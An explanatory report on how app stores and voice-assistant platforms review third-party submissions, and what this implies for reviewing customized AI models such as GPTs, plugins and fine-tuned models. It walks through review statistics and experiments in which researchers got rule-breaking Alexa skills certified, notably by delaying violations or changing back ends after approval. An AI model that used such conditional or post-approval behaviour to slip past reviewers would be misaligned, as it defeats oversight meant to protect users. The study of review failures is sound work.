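# Vetting user-customized AI models: lessons from app store and platform review

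## How platforms review third-party submissions, and what a customized AI model is

An app store distributes software written by outside developers. Apple's App Store and Google Play do this for phones, browser makers run similar stores for extensions, and Amazon and Google have run them for voice assistants. The store's operator usually has people or software check each submission before the public can get it (pre-publication review). It also uses software to check the submitted files, text or behaviour (automated scanning), and it can remove an item after publication (takedown). Operators have done this since the late 2000s, against people who stand to make money by getting past the checks, so there is a long record of what these checks catch and miss.

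AI companies have taken on a similar job with customized models. A customized model is an AI model that someone other than its maker has changed through instructions, attached files or further training. The model it starts from is the base model. A tutoring company might instruct a general chatbot to teach only algebra, or train it further on transcripts of good lessons, and then offer the result to anyone who wants it. Someone has to decide whether to allow that, and someone should monitor the model afterwards. App stores are the obvious precedent, and how much AI companies can learn from them depends on how often app store checks fail and how closely a customized model resembles an app.

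### One submission's way through a store

Suppose a developer writes a budgeting app that also copies the phone's contact list to a server, where the developer sells it.

A developer needs an account before submitting anything. Google said in 2020 that an internal risk engine analyzed the developer's account, history, billing details and device information, and that staff manually reviewed anything suspicious. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give truthful and current information about who they are. Google is also extending identity checks beyond its own store. From 30 September 2026, its *Android developer verification* requires apps in participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to be registered, though people can still install unregistered apps through a more cumbersome process. These checks examine the developer before anyone reviews the app,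 and they cannot distinguish a first-time offender with valid documents from an honest newcomer.

The developer then submits the compiled app, a store description, screenshots and notes for the reviewer. Apple asks for a working demo login, servers that are live during the review, and an explanation of any feature that is not obvious. According to Apple's *App Review*, an app that reads personal data must also include a "purpose string", a sentence telling the user why it needs the data. The budgeting developer would write that access to contacts makes it easier to split bills. A reviewer can judge whether that is plausible and watch the app request permission, but cannot see what happens to the contacts once they reach the server.

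Software does much of the reviewing. Google's analyzer uses static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the app and can expose attacks that need a server or that download code later. Google accepts apps that the analyzer classifies as safe, rejects those it classifies as harmful, and sends unclear cases to human analysts. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app, and in 2025 it added generative AI models to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Apple describes a more labour-intensive process, in which experts review every app and software scans it for malware. Apple reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours, which limits how long anyone can spend on each app.

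Approval covers only the version that the reviewers had, so Apple and Google also review updates. When Google rejects an update, the previous version stays in the store. A post-approval change, meaning a change in what an approved item does after review, is harder to handle. Apple forbids apps from containing hidden or dormant features and from downloading code that introduces or changes functionality. But the developer still controls the server, and a rule against hidden features does not help a reviewer find them. The budgeting app could leave the contacts alone for its first two weeks, or whenever it runs in the reviewers' country. Harmful behaviour that appears only in circumstances a reviewer is unlikely to encounter is called conditional behaviour.

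After publication, the operator gains evidence from real use. Users and security researchers send reports, and Google rechecks published apps. Under Google's *On-device protections*, a scanner built into Android also checks apps on the phone itself, warns the user about suspicious ones, and in extreme cases blocks their installation.

Google's *Enforcement Process* sets out the penalties Google can impose when it concludes that an app breaks the rules. After a removal, the developer may submit a compliant version. A suspension counts as a strike against the account. Terminating the account takes down everything the developer has published and extends to related accounts. Google adds that current users can no longer buy anything in those apps, which implies that the copies already on their phones stay there.

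Apple allows developers one appeal for each rejected submission, and Google allows one for each enforcement action and reinstates an app if it finds that it made an error. Appeals correct only decisions that wrongly go against a developer. The budgeting developer, whose dishonest app was approved, won't report the mistake, so the operator learns of it only if a user notices something or a researcher investigates.

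### Four rates that are easy to confuse

A check's miss rate is the share of rule-breaking submissions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable submissions it flags or rejects. Operators more often publish something close to a rejection rate, the share of all submissions they turn away. Outside researchers more often measure prevalence, the share of items in a store (or among submissions) that break the rules. An invented store with 1,000 submissions shows how the four measures relate.

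| | Rejected | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The store rejected 310 of 1,000 submissions, a rejection rate of 31%. It accepted 60 of the 100 that broke the rules, a miss rate of 60%, and rejected 270 of the 900 that followed them, a false alarm rate of 30%. Despite the many rejections, the prevalence of rule-breaking fell only slightly, from 10% among the submissions to 8.7% in the store (60 of 690).

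The algebra shows why. Write p for prevalence among submissions, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. The rejection rate is then

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

When rule-breakers are a small minority, the second term outweighs the first. If the rejection rate r is 31% and the prevalence p is 10%, a perfect check fits those numbers when f is 23.3%, and a check that misses every rule-breaker fits them when f is 34.4%. Someone who knows only the rejection rate and the prevalence therefore cannot tell whether the check catches every rule-breaker or none.

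This problem is worse in real stores because they enforce many rules at once. If the rule in the table prohibits stealing data, an app that Apple rejects for crashing belongs in the second row, even though Apple was right to reject it. Apple reports that over 40% of unresolved review issues concern completeness, which includes crashes, placeholder content and missing information. Much of what a store rejects may therefore have nothing to do with harm.

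A low share of bad apps in a store is also weak evidence that the check works, since it may mainly reflect how few bad apps were submitted. If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions had broken the rule and the check had still missed 60% of them, fewer than 1% of the published apps would be bad.

The miss rate also applies to each attempt, and a rejected developer can try again. With a miss rate of 60% and independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, because operators keep track of earlier rejections. Google says a rejection does not affect an account's standing, but repeated rejections can lead to a suspension. Apple takes longer to review apps that it has repeatedly rejected for the same violation.

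### Three ways to customize a model

The lightest way to customize a model is to leave the base model unchanged and write instructions for it. The result is a configured chatbot. The best-known example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up without programming. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says a GPT can include written instructions, example prompts, uploaded reference files, selected tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. A reviewer at OpenAI could read all of this and then test the chatbot by talking to it. But the review would not show how the connected services use or store the data they receive, which OpenAI does not audit or control. It also would not cover later changes to the base model, which the instructions only steer. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches GPTs that use it to a similar current one, so a GPT can change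 after approval without the builder changing anything or anyone submitting the change for review.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by altering its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. According to OpenAI, a customer of its fine-tuning service uploads a file of example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The service trains the base model on them for minutes or hours and returns the name of a new model, which the customer can call from their own software. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The result is a hosted model, which means it runs on the provider's servers and the provider can observe, change or stop it. Because the provider holds the dataset, the weights and the finished model, it can screen the examples before training and test the model's behaviour afterwards. Everyone else can examine only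 the behaviour. If a customer starts from a model they have already fine-tuned, the latest dataset covers only the most recent round of training.

When anyone can download and run a model's weights, people can fine-tune it on their own or rented machines without a provider's involvement, then upload the new weights to public repositories such as Hugging Face. A reviewer there has the weights and, given enough computing power, can run the model to see how it behaves. The reviewer can see the training dataset only if the uploader shares it, and nobody can confirm from the weights alone that the shared dataset is the one the uploader used. A takedown stops further downloads from that repository but doesn't remove copies people already have.

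### How a model differs from an app

An app is code that runs inside an operating system that enforces limits. If a budgeting app doesn't declare that it uses the microphone, the phone will not let it record, even if its code tries to. A reviewer can therefore use the declared permissions to put an upper bound on much of the harm the app could do. An analyst who finds code that uploads the contact list also learns something about how the app will behave every time it runs.

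A model's behaviour comes from training and is stored in billions of weights, which nobody can read the way an analyst reads code. A platform also can't stop a model from giving bad medical advice by withholding a permission. The model's response varies with every input, and often between two runs on the same input. If its vocabulary has 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten pieces each, and a reviewer will try perhaps a few thousand. An app with a text box accepts just as many inputs, but its code usually treats nearly all of them alike, and an analyst can read the code and see that it does.

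Reviewing a customized model is in some ways like reviewing an app. Many apps do their important work on servers that store reviewers never inspect, so reviewers have always had to judge apps partly from the outside. Some customized models also have something like permissions. For example, ChatGPT may prompt the user for approval before a GPT sends part of a conversation to an outside service. The methods of app review work fairly well for checking what a customized model can do through its tools, but poorly for checking what it can say.

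### Where customized models reach the public

OpenAI's GPT Store offers configured chatbots called GPTs. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* says that at launch, both people and software reviewed submissions, and users could report a GPT. The current instructions, *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, mention only that OpenAI may check a GPT automatically before publication. Builders may have to verify their identity through billing details or a web domain. They can edit a published GPT and publish the changes with one button, and can appeal if a check blocks them.

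The automatic check can block a GPT by mistake. In *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a builder with paying customers complained about a block that followed a small edit. The GPT had wrongly told a user that it offered backtesting, so the builder added a line to the instructions saying that it did not. The check rejected the new version for possibly promoting violence or hatred. This is one person's account, so it can't establish how often false alarms occur.

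OpenAI is now replacing GPTs with plugins. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and the standard retirement date for existing ones is 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, a plugin can contain skills, an MCP server, or both. An agent skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that extends what an AI agent can do. An MCP server is an outside program that gives the model tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. ChatGPT with a plugin installed uses much the same materials as a custom GPT, so the problems of reviewing configured chatbots also apply to plugins.

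The procedure resembles an app store's more closely than the old one did. As OpenAI describes it, the developer uploads a package, fixes any problems the automated checks find, submits it for review and publishes it after approval. The developer must upload a new package to add or change skills, but OpenAI picks up server changes automatically, and eligible ones go live once they pass automated checks. So the lighter procedure applies to the part developers can most easily change after approval. Some plugins also carry a badge, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* links to a review for quality, reliability and usefulness.

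Fine-tuned models on a provider's service mostly reach people without going through a model store. A company trains one and puts it behind its own website or app, where users may not know that a customized model is answering them. If the product is an iPhone app, Apple's rules apply to the model indirectly. Apple lets apps offer chatbots that aren't embedded in the program it reviews, but it holds the app's developer responsible for them and requires a filter for objectionable material, a way to report content and a way to block abusive users.

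OpenAI said in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service. It is now winding down the self-serve version on a published timetable. It closed training on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July 2026 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

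Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and 14 January 2027 for those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January 2027 will be able to use the result for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

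Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sets its own end dates for training and use. Under the schedule Microsoft (2026) updated in February, existing customers could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September and can run the resulting models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI switches off its own. Training on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini continues until Microsoft retires those base models, and the fine-tuned versions run for another year. The schedule predates OpenAI's May announcement, so Microsoft may have changed it since. Downloadable models have no such schedule, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep training the model and publishing the results, whatever its maker decides.

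## What Apple and Google report about their own review

Apple and Google publish yearly counts of the submissions they rejected, the apps they removed and the developers they banned. The counts run into the millions, and both companies present them as evidence that review works. Neither company publishes a miss rate, the share of harmful submissions that its review approves. A few of the counts give a rough minimum for the number of harmful apps that got through, but most would be about the same whether the review was good or poor.

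### Apple's rejections

According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions that year and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. An app is counted more than once if its developer submits it several times. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes over 1.2 million of the rejections to new apps and nearly 800,000 to updates.

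Apple sorts rejections by the section of its guidelines that the submission broke, and one submission can break several. The sections add up to about 2.7 million grounds for rejection. Half of those (1,354,418) fall under Performance, which covers crashes and unfinished apps, and fewer than 6% (151,159) fall under Safety. Some harms are counted in other sections, such as data theft, which comes under Legal. Apple also counts over 443,000 rejections for privacy violations. Its privacy rules forbid secretly building profiles of users, but they also require every app to link to a privacy policy, so that number could include both developers who planned to sell users' contact lists and developers who forgot the link.

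Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. Most of those developers presumably fixed what Apple had objected to. Some may have persuaded a reviewer that the rejection was wrong, and a few may have hidden the offending feature better. Apple doesn't report how many approvals fall into each group.

Apple rejected 36% of 4,808,685 submissions in 2019, according to court evidence reported in 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts*, and 25% of 7,771,599 in 2024, by the totals in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. The rate may have fallen because developers learned to submit cleaner apps or because reviewers became more lenient. Both sides cited overall rejection rates in the antitrust case that the games company Epic Games brought against Apple over its control of iPhone apps. A footnote in the U.S. District Court for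 the Northern District of California's *Epic v. Apple order* (2021) dismissed them: "That says nothing about the error rate."

### What removals reveal about misses

Removals are more informative, because Apple had approved every app it later removed. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It removed 72,271 of these in a cleanup of outdated apps, which has little to do with harm, and 90,608 for fraud. The remaining 4,000 or so include 1,177 removed for infringing intellectual property and 360 for sexual content.

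If all 90,608 apps were fraudulent when Apple reviewed them, its check missed at least that many. The total would also include fraudulent apps that nobody has detected and those that developers withdrew before Apple noticed. Apple's figures put no upper limit on either group.

Even the lower bound is uncertain, because it may include harmless apps. Apple's fraud category is based on a clause in its developer agreement that, as the court order quotes it, bars misleading or fraudulent conduct and any act intended to interfere with Apple's business practices. A developer could break it by buying fake reviews for a harmless app. Apple (2025) adds that investigating one fraudulent app often leads it to remove others from the same developer, some of which may have been harmless.

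Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for what it calls bait-and-switch. It had approved them as ordinary games or utilities, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and the developers then modified them to commit financial fraud. Apple doesn't state whether these are among the 90,608, though they probably are. The reviewer missed the fraudulent feature if it was already dormant in the submission, but couldn't have found it if the developer added it later from a server.

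The Epic case includes a well-documented example of a dormant feature. On 3 August 2020, Epic added an undisclosed payment option to an update of its game *Fortnite* that let players pay Epic directly and avoid Apple's commission. The option did nothing until Epic's servers sent a signal, and Apple approved the update. Epic activated the option early on 13 August, and Apple removed the game later that morning. Epic had a lawsuit and an advertising campaign ready for the same day, so Apple was bound to notice, whereas a fraudster would not have publicized the change.

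Apple rejected just over 22,000 submissions before publication in 2025 for hidden or undocumented features. This figure can't be combined with the 59,000 removed apps to estimate the share of concealed features that got through review, because one number counts submissions and the other counts apps, the two categories differ, and Apple may have approved many of the removed apps in earlier years. Still, these figures give no evidence that Apple catches most of this behaviour before publication.

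Removals for fraud have also risen steeply. MacTrast gives Apple's 2024 figure as more than 37,000, and the 2025 figure is well over twice that, while submissions grew by 17%. Apple may have become better at finding fraud after approval, fraudsters may have submitted more apps (Apple says that AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions generally), or review may have let more fraudulent apps through.

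It's also a mistake to divide a year's removals by the number of apps in the store. Apple listed 2,172,472 apps in 2025, and 90,608 is 4.2% of that. The result looks like a prevalence, but removals accumulate over a year and the store's total is a count at one moment. How many bad apps are in the store on a given day depends on how long each one survives:

bad apps present at any time = bad apps removed per year × average survival in years.

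Suppose two stores each have 100,000 apps and remove 5,000 fraudulent ones a year, while 5,000 new ones arrive. If fraudulent apps last a week on average in the first store, it contains about 96 at any time, or 0.1% of its apps. If they last a year in the second, it contains 5,000, or 5%, and its users face about fifty times the danger despite the identical removal count. If the fraudulent apps that Apple eventually finds last a month on average, they make up about 0.35% of its store. If they last a year, they make up 4.2%. Apple doesn't publish how long the apps it removed had been available.

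### Google's falling count

Google reported that in 2025 it blocked over 1.75 million policy-violating apps before publication and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. The table compares these figures with those in Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2022* (2023), *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024) and its announcement for 2024. The last column is calculated by division.

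| Year | Apps blocked | Accounts banned | Blocked apps per banned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.43 million | 173,000 | 8 |
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 | 15 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 | 22 |

Google attributes the drop in 2025 to deterrence, saying its protections are "discouraging bad actors from publishing malicious apps". A year earlier, when the count had risen slightly, Google (2025) credited its technology with stopping "more bad apps than ever". Either explanation could be right for its year. But if a rise means that review catches more and a fall means that it deters more, no change in the count could be evidence that review is getting worse.

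The number of blocked apps fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025. Leaving false alarms aside, that number is the number of rule-breaking attempts multiplied by the share the check catches. It would fall by 26% if attempts dropped by 26% and the miss rate stayed the same, or if attempts held steady and the miss rate rose from 10% to 33%.

Some evidence points to fewer attempts to get malicious apps into Google Play. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* suggests that malicious developers are moving elsewhere, and reports that Google's on-device scanner found 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store in 2025, up from 13 million in 2024 and 5 million in 2023. The increase is consistent with a shift away from Google Play, but also with improvements to the scanner. If attackers did move, the store became safer, but Android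 users overall may not be any safer.

Google's account bans fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, while blocked apps rose slightly. This makes a simple deterrence explanation harder to believe, because the two figures should have moved together if both tracked the number of attackers. More likely, a growing share of the blocked apps came from developers Google did not want to ban, or Google changed how readily it bans people.

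Part of the fall probably comes from what Google counts. It has expanded its pre-submission checks, which warn developers about common reasons for rejection such as misused permissions or a broken link to a privacy policy. A developer who fixes the problem at that stage never enters the statistics. The number of apps that Google stopped from getting excessive access to sensitive data fell by about 80%, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 255,000 in 2025, as one would expect if early warnings were working. The warnings are good for users, but they mostly remove honest mistakes from the count. Developers who intend to steal data get the same warnings and can use them to make their apps look more legitimate.

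heise online's *Annual report* wrongly described Google's total for 2023 as more than 2 million Trojan apps, when Google was counting apps that broke any policy. The same article reported that a security company had found about 200 malware apps in 2024. Such finds show that some malware gets through, but not whether Google missed more in 2025 than before.

Early warnings therefore seem the best-supported explanation for at least some of the drop, and deterrence may plausibly explain some of the rest. Google's announcement doesn't give the total number of submissions, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate, let alone rule out a rise in the number of violating apps that review missed.

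### Appeals and wrongful decisions

Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It received 10,127 appeals against account terminations and restored 499 accounts, or 4.9%. Apple says that it removed most of these apps for fraud or illegality and terminated most of these accounts for fraud, and that most appeals fail as a result. That may well be true, but it assumes that Apple identified the fraud correctly, which is what an appeal disputes, and Apple also decides the appeal.

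Most affected developers never appeal. Appeals against termination amounted to about 5% of the 193,035 accounts that Apple terminated that year. The developers who didn't appeal may be mostly fraudsters who opened another account, or they may include honest developers who gave up or never understood the charge. A low reversal rate among those who appealed therefore doesn't show how often Apple wrongly terminated the rest.

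Apple can also reverse a decision without admitting an error. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which EU law requires, covers a smaller set of complaints about removals, suspensions and terminations. In the year to July 2025 Apple reversed 5 of 48 decisions. Over the five years on record it reversed 22 of 211, about 10%. Apple attributes five of those 22 reversals to an investigation that found evidence in the developer's favour. In most of the others the developer had fixed a problem or submitted a plan to fix it. The reversal rate is higher than in Apple's general figures, perhaps because only developers with a strong case file these complaints, but the numbers are small.

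Courts offer another way to contest a termination. Apple terminated Epic's account two weeks after the *Fortnite* change, though nobody disputed that Epic had made the change. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) mentions a more recent federal case in which the AI start-up Ex-Human is challenging its termination for fraud. That case is still pending, so it doesn't establish that Apple was wrong.

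Apple's transparency report includes no appeal figures for ordinary rejections, by far the largest category. In 2021 its head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, testified that developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections and that Apple upheld most of them. iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* reports that Kosmynka offered this as one way to gauge mistakes. It is a poor gauge because a developer who thinks the reviewer is wrong can often get an app out sooner by changing a few words and resubmitting, and mistaken rejections handled that way don't appear in the appeal figures.

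### What came out in court

The record of Epic v. Apple, which went to trial in May 2021, remains the fullest public account of how Apple reviews apps. It is now dated, since most of the evidence covers 2015 to 2020.

Apple had about 500 human reviewers for roughly 100,000 submissions a week, according to documents summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week. Exhibits in AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display* show that 60% of reviews were of updates, which presumably take less time than new apps, so the time per review would have varied. Reviewers had 910 rules and other criteria to check apps against in 2015, according to exhibits quoted in *Inside App Review* (2021). The judge attributed some of the inconsistency that developers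 complained about to this workload, and found that Apple had been slow to hire reviewers or adopt automated tools.

Submissions have since grown to about 175,000 a week. The same 500 people would now have less than seven minutes for each one. Apple may have hired more reviewers, however, and it says that AI helps them focus on the cases that matter.

The order also contains the only figure in the record that resembles an error rate. Apple's former head of app review put it at around 15% in 2015, which the judge called "relatively small". The order doesn't explain which errors the figure covers or how they were measured. If it means the share of all decisions that were wrong, it has the same weakness as a rejection rate. If 10% of submissions broke the rules, a check that missed all of them would still have an error rate of about 15% if it wrongly rejected 5.6% of acceptable apps.

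Eric Friedman, the head of an Apple anti-fraud unit, was less confident. Epic's filings quoted him comparing the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight", 9to5Mac reported. Friedman knew the subject, but he was giving an opinion without figures, and Epic's lawyers picked the remark from a large pile of internal documents because it helped their case. Epic also called the computer scientist James Mickens, who testified that review added only "minimal additional security", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies*. He argued that the phone's operating system does most of the protecting.

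The judge didn't accept all of that. An operating system can ask users whether an app may see their photos, but it can't tell them that the dating app making the request is a fake. A human reviewer can check that an app matches its description and that its permissions suit its purpose, so the judge found that human review plays a meaningful role in stopping apps that trick people. The judge also accepted that Apple had limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after review, and that some malware got through, but said Epic had "only scratched the surface" in showing how much.

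Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, acknowledged at trial in 2021 that the company had tools for collecting data on malware on Macs but not on iPhones. If Apple had no other way to track iPhone malware, it was vouching for its app review without systematically measuring what the review missed.

A later British case against Apple made little new information public. In the uncorrected transcript of the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), Kosmynka explains that Apple's static analysis extracts information for human reviewers and doesn't make the decision itself. When counsel turned to the software Apple had used to detect malware, the tribunal switched off the livestream and continued in private because the relevant documents were confidential.

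### What an operator would have to publish

Operators could already publish one of the two numbers needed to calculate a miss rate, the number of rule-breaking submissions they caught. To get it, they would separate rejections for violations like deliberate data theft from rejections for faults like broken links, and count each app once no matter how many times its developer resubmitted it.

Harmful submissions that reviewers missed are harder to count because nobody has a list of them. The most direct method is to pick approved submissions at random and examine them far more thoroughly than the original reviewers could. Suppose a store approves 7 million submissions in a year, re-examines a random 10,000 and finds that 20 of them, or 0.2%, steal data. That implies about 14,000 misses among all approved submissions. If the store also rejected 26,000 submissions for data theft, its miss rate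 would be 14,000 out of 40,000, or 35%. Because the estimate is based on only 20 finds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 45%, and a rarer kind of harm would need a larger sample. The second examination will also miss some apps, so the estimate is probably low.

Reports of removed apps would be much more useful if they included dates. For each app removed for fraud, an operator could publish when it approved the app, when it removed it, how many people had installed it, and whether the version the reviewers saw already contained the harmful behaviour. Outsiders could then calculate what share of the apps approved in a given month the operator removed for fraud within a year. The operator could also publish who found each fraudulent app. If outside researchers keep finding apps that the operator's own rechecks missed, many more probably remain.

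Measuring false alarms also requires a second team to re-review a random sample of rejections without knowing the first team's decision. An AI company that reviews customized models could collect all of these figures from the start. Outsiders could not judge the accuracy of its review from only a count of blocked models, just as they cannot judge Apple's and Google's from their totals.

An operator can also test its reviewers by having staff submit rule-breaking items from ordinary-looking accounts. If 60 out of 200 get through, the miss rate for that kind of item is about 30%. This method doesn't require an estimate of how many real offenders there are, but the result applies only to the tricks the testers thought of. Neither Apple nor Google includes such a miss rate in its annual figures.

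## Experiments that submitted rule-breaking voice apps for certification

Outside researchers can also test an operator's reviewers by submitting items they know break the rules. The share that gets approved is the miss rate. In 2019 and 2020, a team at Clemson University ran this test on Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, the voice assistants built into smart speakers. Amazon eventually approved every rule-breaking app the team submitted.

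A voice app adds a feature, such as a quiz or a bedtime story, to a voice assistant. Amazon calls these apps skills, and Google called them actions. Each has a front end, hosted by Amazon or Google, which lists the phrases the app understands and the kinds of information it can take from a reply, such as a first name or a city. The back end decides what the app says and usually runs on a server or cloud account that the developer controls. Both companies reviewed apps before publication, a process they called certification. Reviewers could inspect the front end and talk to the app, but they could not inspect the back-end code.

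### The Clemson submissions

For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions for certification between April 2019 and July 2020. Each broke one of 55 content and privacy rules taken from the two companies' policies. Some promoted terrorism or made false medical claims, and one travel skill asked for the user's passport number. Others broke minor rules, such as by giving stock quotes without a disclaimer about how current they were. Five security researchers confirmed that each app contained a violation.

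The team made the violations easy to find. Many of the apps gave one response and then ended, and the story apps asked for personal information in their opening line.

The university's ethics board approved the study. The researchers were also exempted from asking for the reviewers' consent, since warning them would have changed the results. Apps with high-risk content first announced that they contained policy-violating test material and told the listener how to stop. Once an app passed, the researchers removed the offending content, left the harmless version up for a few days, and deleted any data it had collected. Some members of the public enabled the apps, but usage records indicated that none encountered a violation.

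| | Submitted | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Counting resubmissions, Amazon certified all 234 skills and Google certified 39% of the actions. Amazon certified 193 skills (82%) at the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, citing a policy violation for 32 and interface problems for nine, so its reviewers identified a violation in only 14% of first submissions. The researchers then altered the rejected skills to hold back the violation until a later session. Of these, 38 passed on the second attempt and the last three needed at least one more. Google still refused 233 actions after the researchers made the same change.

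### Reading Google's 39%

Google's results were very uneven. Among actions for a general audience, it certified ten of 11 that made false or misleading medical claims and all five that contained graphic violence, but none of the ten that collected health information. Among children's actions, it stopped all 24 whose content was not suitable for all ages, but certified five of 25 that collected personal information. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of violation. If so, the 39% average depends on the mix of violations the researchers chose, which may not resemble what real offenders submit.

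The list of 55 rules is slightly unfair to Google, because Cheng and colleagues attribute some of them to Amazon alone. By a count from their results, 105 of the Google actions tested those Amazon-only rules, and Google certified 49 of these actions. Excluding them lowers Google's certification rate only slightly, from 39% to 36% (99 of 276).

Google's 39% miss rate could also be too low. Google rejected some actions because the spoken warning made them look like unfinished tests, and the results count these rejections as catches even if the reviewer had no objection to the content. A real offender wouldn't include a warning, so Google might have missed more real offenders' actions.

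The experiment also had no control group of acceptable apps, so it did not measure how often certification wrongly rejects them. A check that rejected 61% of all apps, whether or not they broke the rules, would have scored the same as Google's.

### How reviewers missed obvious violations

The researchers could see some of the reviewers' work because their own back ends received the reviewers' replies. Reviewers usually tried fewer than three voice responses. One children's skill asked for a full name, although Amazon's rules forbid children's skills from collecting personal information. The database showed that a reviewer or testing tool had entered full names, and Amazon then certified the skill anyway.

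Amazon also relied heavily on a form in which developers declared what their skill did. It rejected skills whose developers admitted a violation and was likely to pass those whose developers declared none. The developers this catches are almost all honest ones who misunderstood the rules.

The researchers tried to look suspicious by submitting 20 skills from a single account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule. Amazon approved all 20 that day. They also submitted a skill called "Surprising Art facts" that contained hate speech. Amazon rejected it first because no skill may contain such material, then because a children's skill may not, and approved it the third time with the same content. Google was also inconsistent, rejecting and certifying the same action on different occasions. An Amazon employee contacted the researchers to help them publish a skill that Amazon had rejected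 several times.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that poorly trained people did most of the testing by hand, and that Amazon cared more about having many voice apps than about keeping out those that broke its rules. Both guesses are plausible, but the researchers had no inside information.

*Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (Le, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports later submissions that point to a different explanation for some of the approvals. Amazon's published rule is that a skill must declare a permission for the personal information it requests. Le and colleagues submitted a skill that offered kind words and asked for a phone number, and Amazon rejected it because the number had nothing to do with the skill's function. Amazon approved a version that asked for the user's full name and used it in a greeting, even though the skill didn't declare the permission. Amazon seems to have been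 enforcing a looser rule, that the request must suit what the skill does. Reviewers in the Clemson study may therefore have noticed some of the privacy violations and allowed them under this looser rule, but that can't explain why they approved hate speech.

### Changing the app after approval

Neither company required a new review when a developer changed only the back end. Cheng and colleagues got certification for a children's skill that asked for a first name, then changed the question and collected a full name in their own test. The front end limits such changes somewhat, because it passes on only the kinds of replies it was set up to recognize. The researchers therefore had to include an oddly broad field, which also accepted street names, in the version that Amazon reviewed. A careful reviewer could have asked why a children's skill needed that field.

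Christopher Lentzsch and colleagues made a similar change to a published skill, according to NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon’s Alexa* (2021). Amazon rejected the criticism, telling Threatpost (2021) that it continually monitors live skills and blocks offending ones during certification or quickly deactivates them.

Tests by Le and colleagues partly support Amazon. The researchers altered three approved skills to ask for personal information without a reason, and Amazon removed them after seven days. It removed five more within about a week. Amazon's testers repeated the same kind of reply often enough to trigger requests that appeared only once in 20 or 30 times, or only after ten interactions. This was an improvement since the Clemson study, in which delaying the violation had been enough to get a skill past certification.

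The monitoring still missed skills that misbehaved only at certain times or after a particular sequence of replies. One of them stayed in the store for several months, until the researchers withdrew it. Changes after approval are also a problem for mobile stores, but their operators at least have a copy of the app's code.

### What the live stores contained

Despite these weak checks, Cheng and colleagues found few rule-breaking apps among those already on offer. Of 755 children's skills on Alexa, chosen because they had a privacy policy or low ratings, 31 (4%) broke a rule. Only one of Google's 114 children's actions did. In a survey of 203 users, 71% of those with Alexa and 90% of those with Google Assistant said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content.

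In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues counted violations on a much larger scale with a program that converses with voice apps. The program opens an app with a sample phrase from the store page, determines whether the reply is a question and of what kind, and generates an answer. It then starts again to try the answers it skipped, building a tree of possible conversations. It also checks the app's text, audio and images against 52 rules. The team tested 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions, and flagged 6,079 skills (11%) and 175 actions (3%) as potentially breaking at least one rule.

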